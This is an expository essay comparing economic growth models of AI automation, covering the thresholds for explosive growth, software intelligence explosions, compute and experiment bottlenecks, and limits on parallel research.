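Erdil and Besiroglu have a second argument that does not depend on research. If machines can do every job and land is not scarce, capital and AI labor have no diminishing returns when they grow together, even if r is zero and technology never improves. The growth rate then depends on how much AI labor a given investment buys.

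They assume that labor has an exponent of 0.7 and use the size of the American workforce and capital stock. If s is the fraction of output that the economy saves, growth exceeds 30% a year when

cost of one AI worker < $150,000 · s^(10/7)

To estimate the cost, they assume that AI software becomes as efficient as the human brain, which by one estimate performs 10^15 operations per second. At 2023 chip prices, enough computing power for one worker then costs about $15,000, and the economy has to save 20% of its output, an ordinary saving rate. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, the cost rises to $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produces. But in their figures the price of computing power halves about every 2.5 years, which would bring the cost back down to $15,000 in a little over eight years.

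The calculation leaves out the cost of robots, about $100,000 each for some industrial uses, and the rise in chip prices that such demand would cause. It also gives a steady high growth rate rather than unlimited acceleration. But it implies that a severe parallelization penalty would not be enough to rule out growth of 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore consider it very unlikely that unexpectedly difficult research would prevent explosive growth in that sense.

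### Several kinds of research

The models so far have a single stock of technology. In practice, research on AI software and computer chips improves AI labor directly, while other research makes the whole economy more productive. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides research into sectors that help one another. Better chips provide more AI labor, which can then work on software, general technology, or the next generation of chips.

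With several stocks growing at once, the condition for an explosion comes from a table of exponents, or matrix. Each row shows how strongly the stocks affect the yearly increase in one of them. For the model with only technology and capital, the matrix is:

| | Exponent on A | Exponent on K |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly increase in A | 1 − β | λκ |
| Yearly increase in K | 1 | α |

Davidson and colleagues show that growth explodes if this matrix has an eigenvalue above one. An eigenvalue is a number by which the matrix multiplies a particular combination of the stocks. In these models, an eigenvalue above one means there is a mix of growth rates at which every stock's growth speeds up at once.

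The case with two stocks, capital and technology, shows why this test generalizes the loop gain. Ignoring depreciation, technology growth speeds up if capital grows more than β/(λκ) times as fast as technology. Capital growth speeds up if capital grows less than 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Both can happen at once only if 1/(1−α) exceeds β/(λκ), which is the condition G > 1. Each additional research sector adds a row and a column to the matrix, but the test stays the same.

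In the version that Davidson and colleagues calibrate, AI labor equals the number of chips times chip quality times software quality. Output pays for the chips, and research improves both kinds of quality. Let *f* be the share of people's tasks that machines take over in a sector. One can then follow a 1% increase in AI labor around each loop and add up how much more AI labor it creates.

In goods production, people's tasks have a combined exponent of 0.6, so 1% more AI labor raises output by 0.6*f* percent. Ordinary capital has an exponent of 0.4, so investment multiplies this gain by 1/0.6. Output eventually rises by *f* percent, which buys *f* percent more chips. In general research, 1% more AI labor raises technology by *rf* percent and output by *rf*/0.6 percent. In software and chip research, it leads to better software or chips, which directly increase AI labor by *rf* percent.

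| Where AI labor works | Returns to research r | Percentage added to AI labor |
|---|---|---|
| Goods production | – | 1 · f |
| General research | 0.32 | 0.53 · f |
| Software research | about 1 | 1 · f |
| Chip research | 5 | 5 · f |

Growth explodes if the last column adds up to more than one. If *f* is the same everywhere, the sum is 7.5*f*, so the threshold for *f* is 13%. Without the software and chip sectors, the sum exceeds one exactly when G does.

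The value of r for software is a compromise between 0.825 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.3 for other software. The value for chips comes from the long record of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. This value implies that 1% more research effort eventually makes chips 5% better. Automating a task in chip research therefore counts five times as much as automating one in goods production, and about ten times as much as automating one in general research. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, instead gives a factor of ten for chip research relative to goods production, which does not match these weights.

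They also report that automating 8% of tasks would already double the steady growth rate. The growth rate rises slowly as the first few percent of tasks are automated and then very fast, because each round of feedback adds to the next, as in the earlier formula 1/(1−G).

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, from Forethought, the research group where Davidson works, gives rough odds that each loop could keep AI progress accelerating by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These odds are judgements, not outputs of the model, but they are also higher for the loops that involve hardware.

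### Why the threshold falls from 75% to 13%

The two figures differ partly because they measure different things. Davidson's 75% is a share of income, and it includes the 40% that capital already earns. To raise the capital share from 40% to 75%, machines would have to take over 58% of the tasks that people do now. The 13% is a share of those tasks, and automating that many would raise the capital share only to 48%.

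The rest comes from the additional research sectors, as the thresholds for smaller versions of the model show:

| Model | Share of people's tasks that machines must take over |
|---|---|
| Davidson's model of 2021 | 58% |
| Goods and general research | 65% |
| The same, plus software research | 39% |
| The same, plus chip research | 13% |

The threshold rises from 58% to 65% mainly because the newer model has no ordinary capital in research. Software research then lowers the threshold to 39%, and chip research lowers it to 13%. The headline figure depends mostly on the value r = 5 for chips. If chips became as hard to improve as software, with r = 1, the threshold would be 28%. Moore's law held over decades when transistors had a lot of room to shrink, and it is uncertain how much longer such gains can continue.

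The parallelization penalty enters each research sector through that sector's own r = λ/β. It does not affect goods production, where machines don't have to discover anything. Halving λ in every research sector while holding β fixed would raise the threshold from 13% to 23%, and cutting λ to a tenth would raise it to about 60%. Both increases are large, but AI that can do most jobs could still meet either threshold.

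With full automation of every sector, the penalty matters even less. Suppose land has a 5% share, taken from the exponent on people's tasks. AI labor in goods production then contributes 0.92 to the sum, and research has to contribute only the remaining 0.08. At the estimated values, research contributes 6.5. The penalty would have to reduce r by almost 99% in all three research sectors to prevent an explosion. If general research were the only kind, a reduction of about 84% would be enough.

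The penalty matters much more when automation is concentrated in research. In their best-known simulation, Davidson and colleagues let AI do all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector, and output becomes infinite within six years. Using the weights above, software research contributes 1 to the sum and the other sectors together contribute 0.33. Halving λ in all the research sectors would reduce the total from 1.33 to 0.69 and prevent the explosion. An explosion in this scenario therefore requires both a mild penalty and high returns to software research, whereas an economy that automates everything needs neither.

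### The knife-edge objection

Samuel Hammond, who wrote the FAI essay, thinks these forecasts share the knife-edge condition of models with fixed technology, in which a tiny change in α decides whether growth dies out or output becomes infinite. The condition α + r > 1 is an inequality, which leaves more room for error. At the estimated values of α = 0.9 and r = 0.32, the sum is 1.22, so full automation puts the economy above the threshold. The sum is still 1.06 if r is only half as large, and 1.12 if α is 0.8.

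Davidson argues that steady growth requires a parameter to take an exact value, and the economist Jakub Growiec proved in 2007 that this is true of a wide class of models in which growth comes from within the economy. The main exception is the model in which population growth sustains economic growth, but it doesn't support a forecast of constant growth either, because the United Nations expects population growth to slow considerably this century. Davidson still gives a probability of about 25% that income per person in the leading economies will keep growing at 2% a year until 2100, because some unknown mechanism might keep growth steady.

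Hammond prefers newer models in which the variety of products grows along with the economy. A pizzeria may keep becoming more productive by reinvesting its profits, but at some point its customers want hamburgers, and its ideas about pizza are of little use for making them. Increasing returns within each firm then don't produce increasing returns for the whole economy.

Davidson examines a prominent model of this kind, which Pietro Peretto published in 2020. In the model, new firms enter at just the rate that spreads research thinly enough to keep growth constant, apparently without requiring any exact condition. But the model has strange implications. The number of firms has to grow faster than the population, even though a few companies dominate many real industries. The model also implies that output would become infinite in finite time if a government banned new firms.

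Davidson also suspects that the model hides an exact condition, since each firm's fixed costs have to rise in proportion to its technology. Peretto confirmed to him that growth would not be exponential if fixed costs rose with technology to the power 0.9 instead. There may be a good reason for the exact proportion, because otherwise fixed costs might eventually make up either none or all of a firm's costs. So the model remains a possible explanation of steady growth, but it doesn't show that a forecast of explosive growth is more fragile than one of steady growth.

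Hammond's doubts about the size of r are harder to dismiss. He expects r to drift toward zero unless there is a major technological breakthrough, and at zero the research loop would break. At a capital share of 0.95, though, r could fall to a sixth of its estimated value before the loop broke. His evidence for the decline is also thin. He points to Qatar, where an almost unlimited supply of migrant workers makes an additional worker worth very little to employers. This illustrates diminishing returns to one input in production, which every model here already includes, and provides little evidence about research.

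Hammond also argues that output cannot run far ahead of what people want to consume. If the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, production would outstrip demand and profits would collapse. The models don't require this behavior. With a saving rate of 20%, people consume the other 80% of output, and their consumption grows as fast as the economy. People might not want to consume that much, in which case the saving rate and the value of additional output would both change in ways that the models leave out. Hammond expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but only for a time and without sustained growth of 30% a year.

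### Tasks that only people can do

All these thresholds assume the Cobb–Douglas form. Aghion and colleagues and Jones and Tonetti consider cases where tasks substitute for one another less easily than that form implies. In those cases, the tasks that only people can do become bottlenecks, so the feedback weakens as AI workers multiply.

Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks are important in the economy and that the 13% threshold leaves them out. They respond that growth can still explode if machines keep taking over new tasks fast enough to offset the weakening feedback. Automating 13% of tasks once would no longer be enough, and the outcome would depend on how quickly AI learned to do the rest.

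If some tasks stay with people permanently, the explosion has to end, but output could rise a great deal first. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an economy where machines do 90% of tasks at almost no cost and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Everyone can then work on the remaining 10%, which puts ten times as many people on each of those tasks and raises output tenfold. Output rises another tenfold because machines can do almost unlimited work on the automated tasks, so those tasks no longer limit it. Output therefore rises a hundredfold in total, and growth would average more than 30% a year if the transition took less than about 18 years. With 25% of tasks left to people and an elasticity of one third, output rises only eightfold, and Erdil and Besiroglu concede that bottlenecks this severe could well prevent explosive growth.

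## The case from automating research alone: faster steady growth or a software runaway

AI may learn to do research before it can build houses or look after patients. The research automation share κ then approaches one while goods production still needs people. In two models of this case, growth explodes if the parallelization exponent λ is larger than the difficulty exponent β, which means returns to research r are above one. The models give opposite results because they apply this condition to different technologies. Trammell and Korinek apply it to technology across the whole economy and get a somewhat higher steady growth rate. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, applies it to AI software, where a runaway looks plausible.

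### A higher steady rate

Trammell and Korinek assume that machines remain poor substitutes for workers in goods production. Technology makes each worker more effective, and capital keeps pace with output, so output is proportional to A · L. Capital is then proportional to A · L as well. If machines do all the research and a constant fraction of capital goes to it, so is research effort. The research equation becomes

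growth rate of A ∝ (A · L)^λ · A^(−β) = A^(λ−β) · L^λ

With a constant population, growth speeds up only if λ exceeds β. If the population grows at the rate n and technology at a steady rate g, research effort grows at g + n. Steady growth then requires λ(g + n) = βg, so

g = rn/(1 − r)

At r = 1/3, long-run growth in income per person is n/2, compared with n/3 when people do the research. If the population growth rate n is 1% a year, fully automating research would raise that growth from 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

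The earlier table for fully automated research gives larger numbers for the same r, such as technology growth of 0.75n at a capital share of 0.4. A multiplies output directly in that table but multiplies only labor here, so here A already includes the contribution of capital and the loop gain is r.

The two versions agree if r changes with the unit, from 1/3 for output to 1/2 for labor at a capital share of one third. Automating research then raises growth in output per person from n/2 to n. Trammell and Korinek use 1/3 with the labor measure, which gives a smaller effect. Neither version comes close to an explosion. In output units, an explosion still requires α + r > 1, so at today's capital share r would have to exceed about two thirds, twice the usual estimate.

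### The surge on the way there

Growth could be much faster than this for a while. Only a small share of today's capital does research, so research effort can grow faster than the economy until that share is large. Like Erdil and Besiroglu, Trammell and Korinek suppose that AI software becomes as efficient as the human brain. The Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could then run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The capacity of those chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. Spending on information processing equipment is still below 2% of American output, so it could expand a lot before a shortage of workers to build chips limits it.

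The expansion has a limited long-run effect. Suppose the fraction of capital that does research rises tenfold and stays there. In the steady state, technology is proportional to that fraction raised to the power r/(1−r). At r = 1/3, income per person ends up 3.2 times as high as it would otherwise have been, and growth returns to n/2. The penalty makes the initial surge smaller, with the pace of new ideas rising tenfold if λ is 1 but only 3.2-fold if λ is 0.5.

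Faster research can also discourage investment in research. In some growth models, an inventor profits only until a competitor comes up with something better, and faster research shortens that period. Trammell and Korinek describe an example by Aghion and colleagues in which innovation has two stages and AI speeds up one of them. Investors in the other stage lose their monopoly sooner, so they invest less, and growth falls on balance. AI companies do not seem discouraged so far. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), they are investing a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program combined.

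### Better algorithms on the same chips

In the economy-wide loop, a new idea increases research effort only after it raises output and that output pays for machines. Better software can increase research effort more directly. If a better algorithm lets an AI researcher run on half the computing power, the same data center can run twice as many AI researchers almost immediately. Eth and Davidson therefore ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without new chips, a scenario they call a software intelligence explosion.

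Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software and C for the amount of computing power, or compute, that runs AI researchers. The number of AI researchers is C · A. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, puts this into the research equation. In the notation used here, the result is

growth rate of A ∝ (C · A)^λ · A^(−β) = C^λ · A^(λ−β)

With C fixed, growth explodes if λ exceeds β. (Ord writes r for 1 + λ − β, which is above one under the same condition.) The equation is the same as for automated research in the whole economy, with compute in place of labor, but r is different for software. Forethought gives a range of 0.5 to 2, above the one third for the whole economy, and most of the disagreement is about the value for software.

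Forethought illustrates the threshold with AI researchers who each write one paper a month. After enough papers, software efficiency doubles and the same chips can run twice as many researchers. Their example has no parallelization penalty, so the last column adds one:

| Papers needed for successive doublings | Months for each, λ = 1 | Months for each, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 4.2, 9 |
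| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 2, 2.1, 2.3 |

In the first row, research gets harder faster than the workforce grows, so progress slows toward zero. In the second row, without a penalty, r is 1.7 and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. At λ = 0.5, two researchers produce only 1.41 times as much useful work as one. That lowers r to 0.85, and each doubling takes longer than the last.

A fizzle can still begin quickly. In another of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold within a year. This example also leaves out the parallelization penalty.

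Growing compute changes what happens below the threshold. Let c now stand for the growth rate of compute. The number of AI researchers grows at c + g, and steady growth requires λ(c + g) = βg, so

g = rc/(1 − r)

This is Trammell and Korinek's formula with compute growth instead of population growth. At r = 0.5, software improves as fast as compute grows, and at r = 0.8 it improves four times as fast. If compute kept doubling every ten months, software at r = 0.5 would also double every ten months, with no human researchers. This progress is fast but steady, and it lasts only as long as compute keeps growing. Spending on chips cannot outgrow the economy forever, so in the long run c depends on output and on progress in chip technology.

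### Compute for experiments

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and better software does not necessarily provide more tests. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, let research effort depend on both cognitive labor and compute for experiments. They hold all compute fixed, and the condition for a runaway then depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments:

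| Elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments | Condition for a runaway |
|---|---|
| Above one | λ > β |
| Exactly one | (1 − γ)λ > β |
| Below one | β < 0 |

In the middle case, γ is the exponent on experiments. Improved software multiplies only the thinking, whose exponent is 1 − γ, so the effective parallelization exponent falls from λ to (1 − γ)λ. If γ is one half, r has to exceed 2. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* how one could measure such exponents. In a lab that minimizes its costs, each input's exponent equals its share of research spending, but most of the necessary figures are not public.

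When the elasticity is below one, the fixed number of experiments caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Even with no parallelization penalty, growth can then accelerate only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu find this condition fairly implausible because a fixed team of human researchers would produce an explosion under it too.

Forethought mainly replies that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If researchers could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, they could run a great many experiments at that scale. The number of experiments would then grow with A, just as the number of researchers does, and the condition would return to λ > β. But this works only if experiments at a fixed level of capability remain informative. Labs use much of their efficiency gains to build more capable systems. If researchers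 have to test an idea on a system near the frontier, each test takes as many chips as before, and the number of tests stays the same.

Experiments can be run at a smaller scale. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers could also design experiments better and stop unpromising ones early. But as Whitfill and Wu point out, a constant saving in compute does not change the threshold. Running tests with a thousandth of the compute makes research faster, but the original condition is restored only if the saving keeps growing as software improves.

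Whitfill and Wu also tried to estimate the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, yet labor's share of spending fell. This suggests that labs replaced labor with compute, and the estimated elasticity is 2.58. In a second version, they count experiments near the frontier instead of raw compute. Frontier models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The same spending pattern then suggests that labs spent more on experiments because they could not replace them with labor, and the estimate is −0.10, indistinguishable from zero.

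The second estimate would rule out a software runaway, and the first would leave it possible. Neither is reliable, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu, lacking data, assume that every lab in every year used one third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption largely fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two sources may draw the line between research and training differently, but a discrepancy this large affects the quantity that the second version depends on.

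Compute may also affect how much new algorithms help. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that new algorithms have helped large models more than small ones. In the extreme case, an algorithm brings no benefit until someone has enough compute to use it, so capabilities would eventually stagnate on a fixed stock of chips even if AI researchers kept inventing new algorithms.

Trammell and Korinek suggest that research may also need information that only real economic activity produces. Language models advanced quickly by learning from the internet, but further progress may require records of what people learn on the job. These data would be scarce and would grow with economic output rather than with software efficiency, so the fast software loop would slow to the pace of the economy. How far this applies depends on the field. Chan and colleagues note that models already learn from their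 own attempts at math and coding problems with checkable answers, whereas biology may require slower and more expensive feedback from the physical world.

Finally, the equations treat progress as continuous, but training a leading model can take three months or more. Ord shows that if each round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, software cannot reach infinity in finite time, however large the gain per round, though it can still grow faster than any exponential. Forethought expects labs to shorten the rounds by using part of each efficiency gain to train faster. For example, a 30-fold gain could cut training time to a third and leave a tenfold gain for a more capable system. Ord agrees that this could work for a while but doubts that training time can keep falling toward zero.

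### More capable AI and more copies of it

All these equations treat research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this would let some number of first-year computer science students outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore divides research into tasks and distinguishes gains in efficiency, which let AI do more work per unit of compute on tasks it can already do, from gains in capability, which let it do more of the tasks.

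Let a 1% improvement in AI technology raise efficiency by η% and shrink the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is σ, which is below one, so a task that goes slowly holds up the others. With compute and human staff fixed, a runaway requires both

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

The first condition requires the number of effective AI researchers to grow fast enough to outpace rising difficulty. When η is one, it matches Forethought's condition. Without efficiency gains, further automation only spreads the same compute over more tasks.

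The second condition concerns the tasks that still need people. Even with unlimited AI labor, research effort has a ceiling, which rises as people concentrate on fewer tasks. At Tadepalli's central value of σ = 0.61, halving the share of tasks done by people raises the ceiling about sixfold. The same mechanism produced the hundredfold rise in output in Erdil and Besiroglu's example, where people still did 10% of tasks. In Tadepalli's model, growth can explode even though AI never takes over every research task, if the remaining human share shrinks quickly enough.

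The parallelization exponent, λ, multiplies the left side of both conditions. If λ falls by a fifth while β stays the same, each advance in technology has to improve AI's efficiency and capability by 25% more to meet them. Rapid progress on one cannot make up for too little on the other.

Tadepalli expresses the conditions as two ratios, both of which must exceed one. The efficiency ratio is λη/β. Each year, the compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen about 2.5-fold and research staff has grown about 2.4-fold, which gives a ratio of 1.07. For capability, he uses the time horizon measured by the evaluation organization METR, which is the length of task that AI completes with a 50% success rate. In his data, it has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of this growth to software. He calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human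 work, and arrives at a capability ratio of 3.45.

Efficiency clears its threshold by a much smaller margin than capability does. With β held fixed, lowering λ by 7% would push efficiency below its threshold, but capability would stay above its threshold until λ had fallen by 71%. When Tadepalli varies all the inputs over their plausible ranges, both conditions hold in 49% of the draws, and efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80%. He warns that the 49% is not a probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out compute for experiments. If a fixed number of experiments had an exponent of 0.1 in research effort, the efficiency ratio would drop from 1.07 to 0.96.

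### How much each model speeds up the next

Tadepalli's conditions describe where the loop leads if current trends in automation continue. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong it is now. They follow an improvement in algorithms to more capable AI, from there to greater research effort, and back to better algorithms. Progress accelerates without additional inputs if

r · (response of research effort to AI capability) · (response of capability to better algorithms) > 1

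Both responses are elasticities, meaning the percentage change in one quantity when the other rises by 1%. The penalty affects only r, because λ is the elasticity of new algorithmic improvements to research effort. Bottlenecks in human labor or compute affect the middle factor, which falls if more capable AI no longer adds much to research.

They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so they set r at one. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. For the next tripling to come at least as quickly, that 7-point gain has to triple research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point.

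The evidence suggests that AI is still below this requirement. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. In a survey between the two releases, Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive. If none of this gain existed in early 2025, productivity rose by about 9% a point, so the product of the three factors is a little under 0.6. If λ were half as large with the same β, the requirement would double to about 31% a point.

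Both sides of this comparison are rough. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If so, the loop is even weaker. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they expect the effect of each point to have risen. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the share of its research and development that AI carries out with only broad human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. They conclude that the productivity gains have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it.

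### What a software runaway would do to output

In these models a runaway multiplies the number of AI researchers, so Ord calls it a labor explosion. He considers it a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. Neither more AI researchers nor more intelligent ones would automatically make farms or hospitals more productive. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Only narrow capabilities have to improve for the software loop to accelerate. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to improve faster in the near term, with fast progress in mathematics and coding, where AI can check its results, and much slower progress in messier work.

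Even if AI becomes good at every kind of research, Chan and colleagues see reasons why technology in the physical world might not speed up much. Experiments take time, new materials need supply chains, and regulators have to approve products.

In Trammell and Korinek's model with r = 1/3, a thousandfold increase in research effort eventually raises technology and output per person tenfold, not counting any feedback from higher output to compute. Software would provide that increase if it improved a thousandfold before nearing its limits and all of the improvement went into general research. A tenfold gain equals 115 years of growth at 2% a year. If laboratory work that AI cannot speed up accounts for half the exponent in research, the gain is only 3.2-fold. Either gain would be enormous, but growth would slow again afterward.

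Growth might keep accelerating if the extra income paid for more compute. Cunningham and colleagues' model with economic feedback includes a loop in which more capable AI brings in revenue, the revenue buys compute for training, and the compute makes AI more capable. This loop requires no new ideas, so λ does not appear in it. A single company can run it with its own revenue long before AI has much effect on the wider economy.

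Trammell and Korinek expect automated research to matter most through its effect on production. Machines that can do all human work seem possible in principle, and automated research would help develop them sooner. A surge in growth that would be temporary if only research were automated could then become permanent, because the capital share would also rise, which could push the economy past the threshold even with low returns to research.

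## The case that parallel research has a ceiling

All the conditions above treat the parallelization exponent λ as a constant. Doubling the number of researchers then speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether the research force grows from ten to twenty or from ten billion to twenty billion. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026), an essay accompanying Trammell's paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, argues that this is the wrong form for the penalty. His *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* lists studies that use this standard equation, including Davidson's 2021 report and two 2025 models of an intelligence explosion.

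His example is doubling the productivity of a factory that makes robots. Suppose today's engineers would need a year to do it. A year contains about 53,000 ten-minute intervals, so with λ = 1 the research equation implies that 53,000 times as many engineers could finish the job in ten minutes. At λ = 0.5 it would take 2.8 billion times as many, and at λ = 0.25 about 8 × 10^18 times as many. A heavier penalty means more engineers are needed, but the equation always implies that some number of them could finish in ten minutes.

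Trammell finds this implausible. The engineers have to identify possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over. A very accurate simulator of the production line might let them run the tests in parallel, but without one, adding engineers cannot eliminate the time these steps take. A future factory with better tools and robots might redesign and rebuild itself much faster, but current tools limit how much research effort anyone can use today.

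### The smaller of two quantities

Goods production has no such cap, because a second factory can repeat what the first one does, while a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing. More researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. Trammell calls the means of doing this parallelization technology. One example is Anthropic's agent teams, which let many AI agents work on a single project.

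Effective research effort is then the smaller of two quantities, the raw effort R and the effort P that parallelization technology can absorb. One way to write this is

growth rate of A = c · min(R, P)^λ · A^(−β)

While R is below P, this is the familiar research equation. Once R exceeds P, another researcher adds nothing, as if λ had dropped to zero. λ and P measure different things, so a field with almost no parallelization penalty at its present size could still have a low ceiling.

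The ceiling on research effort in Tadepalli's model comes instead from the tasks that AI cannot do. If L human researchers do a share h of all tasks, effective effort cannot exceed either the total of human and AI labor or L/h^(1/(1−σ)), where σ is again the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At his central value of σ = 0.61, if a thousand people still do 10% of the tasks, research effort cannot exceed the equivalent of about 370,000 researchers. If they do only 1%, the cap is about 134 million. This cap disappears when AI does every task, but Trammell's ceiling remains because it depends on how research divides into parts, not on who does them.

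A company cannot get past this ceiling by buying more chips either, because more chips raise R but do not by themselves raise P. In Whitfill and Wu's model, by contrast, a fixed stock of compute causes the shortage of experiments, so more chips would relieve it.

### A rising ceiling

Over the long run, the important question is how quickly P rises as technology improves. A simple rule illustrates the possibilities. Suppose P is proportional to A^p, so that technology that is 1% better raises the ceiling by p%. While the ceiling limits research,

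growth rate of A ∝ A^(λp − β)

Growth then accelerates only if λp exceeds β, or equivalently if rp exceeds one. In the loop where AI improves its own software on a fixed stock of chips, raw research effort rises in proportion to A. If λ is above β, so that the usual model predicts an explosion, Trammell's three cases correspond to three ranges of p:

| How fast parallelization technology improves | In the illustration | Result |
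|---|---|---|
| At least as fast as research inputs | p of 1 or more | The usual explosion |
| More slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier | p between β/λ and 1 | A slower explosion |
| Just fast enough to sustain exponential growth | p = β/λ | Steady growth, perhaps at a higher rate than before |

In the illustration, ideas become harder to find as the frontier advances, and A^β represents the extra effort they require. If p is below β/λ, the ceiling rises too slowly to sustain even steady growth, and progress fades.

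Estimates for AI research give an idea of the stakes. Chan and colleagues average the results for three areas of the field and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. They assume that software efficiency doubles in 4.5 months at first and calculate that full automation would make progress ten times as fast within about 17 months. The same calculation with a ceiling that limits research from the start gives:

| p | Months until progress is ten times as fast |
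|---|---|
| 1 | 17 |
| 0.9 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 55 |
| 0.75 | 148 |
| 0.72 or less | never |

Even with no parallelization penalty (λ = 1.40), a ceiling with p = 0.8 more than triples the wait for explosive growth. Nobody has measured p, and a difference of a few hundredths can change the wait from a few years to more than a decade, or prevent explosive growth entirely.

Steady growth looks like a knife-edge condition here, since p has to equal β/λ exactly. It needs no such coincidence if something outside the loop also raises the ceiling, much as population growth sustains growth in Jones's model. Let the ceiling rise by a further h% a year on its own account. Technology then grows steadily when λ(h + pg) = βg, so

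g = rh/(1 − rp)

as long as rp is below one. With r = 1/3 and p = 0, a ceiling that rises by 6% a year allows technology to grow by 2% a year. If the number of human researchers had been growing by 1% a year, technology would have grown by only 0.33%. Automation can thus make growth six times as fast without making it accelerate.

### What happens to a high capital share

For the economy as a whole, a ceiling removes much of the advantage of a high capital share. When machines do all the research and capital keeps pace with output, research inputs rise as A^(1/(1−α)), which is A^10 at a capital share of 0.9. This large exponent is the reason that an explosion could survive a heavy parallelization penalty in the earlier calculations. With a ceiling, additional machines stop contributing to research once R exceeds P. An explosion of technology then requires two conditions:

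r/(1−α) > 1 and rp > 1

At r = 1/3, the second condition requires p to be above 3. Each 1% improvement in technology would have to raise the amount of research effort that people and machines can usefully apply at one time by more than 3%. Raising the capital share from 0.9 to 0.99 does not lower this threshold.

The ceiling also limits what one can conclude from past returns to research. If AI algorithms have improved more slowly than research inputs have grown, the software loop does not explode on a fixed stock of chips, with or without a ceiling. If they have improved faster, the standard equation predicts an explosion, but in Trammell's model one may or may not occur. He thinks parallelization technology has usually stayed ahead of the supply of researchers, so the supply was the tighter limit. If so, one can learn little from the historical record about how high the ceiling is or how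 fast it can rise.

Chan and colleagues express a similar doubt about their own calculation, because economists have checked these models against growth rates of a few percent a year, far below what an intelligence explosion could produce. This is a good reason to distrust extrapolation, but it isn't evidence that the ceiling is close. Researchers have nearly always been the scarce input, as we would expect whether the ceiling were just above today's level of research or a million times higher.

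### Experiments that have to wait for one another

Trammell shows that adding chips won't make it feasible to run every experiment at once and keep the best result. A model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, a number about three trillion digits long. Storing all of these versions with today's technology would fill a space too large for light to have crossed since the Big Bang. Researchers therefore have to choose which few possibilities to try, and they choose better when they know the results of earlier trials.

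This gives research what he calls serial depth. Some computations in training runs and experiments cannot start until others have finished. Suppose a project takes 12 months, including 3 months of training runs that must follow one another. Unlimited researchers could at most eliminate the other 9 months, which would make the project four times as fast. More of the same chips would let more projects run side by side, but each would still need 3 months for its training runs. Chips that run twice as fast would cut that to a month and a half and raise the maximum speedup to eight times.

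Rising difficulty can make the problem worse by increasing the number of experiments that have to run one after another. If doubling the quality of software takes 20 successive rounds of experiments that last a week each, it will take at least 20 weeks, however many researchers work on it. If the next doubling takes 30 rounds, each round has to last less than about 4.7 days for progress to speed up. Better judgement might reduce the number of rounds and better hardware might shorten them, but adding researchers who wait for the same results does neither.

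### Coordinating a million researchers

The other source of the ceiling is the need to coordinate thinking. In Trammell's account, a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid duplicating one another's plans, learn from one another's results, spread out across promising directions and fit their work together. Only a finite number can do this productively at any given time.

AI systems may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior) and background information, and they can exchange code and experiment logs without years of education. Trammell therefore expects that switching from human to machine researchers could cause a large one-time increase in how many can work together.

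A one-time jump raises P without changing p, so it does not alter the long-run condition, but it could postpone the ceiling for a long time. In the illustration, if P starts at 100 times R and p is 0.5, software has to improve 10,000-fold before research effort reaches the ceiling. If software hit its physical limits after a thousandfold improvement, research effort would never get that far. If P started at only 10 times R, research effort would reach the ceiling after a hundredfold improvement.

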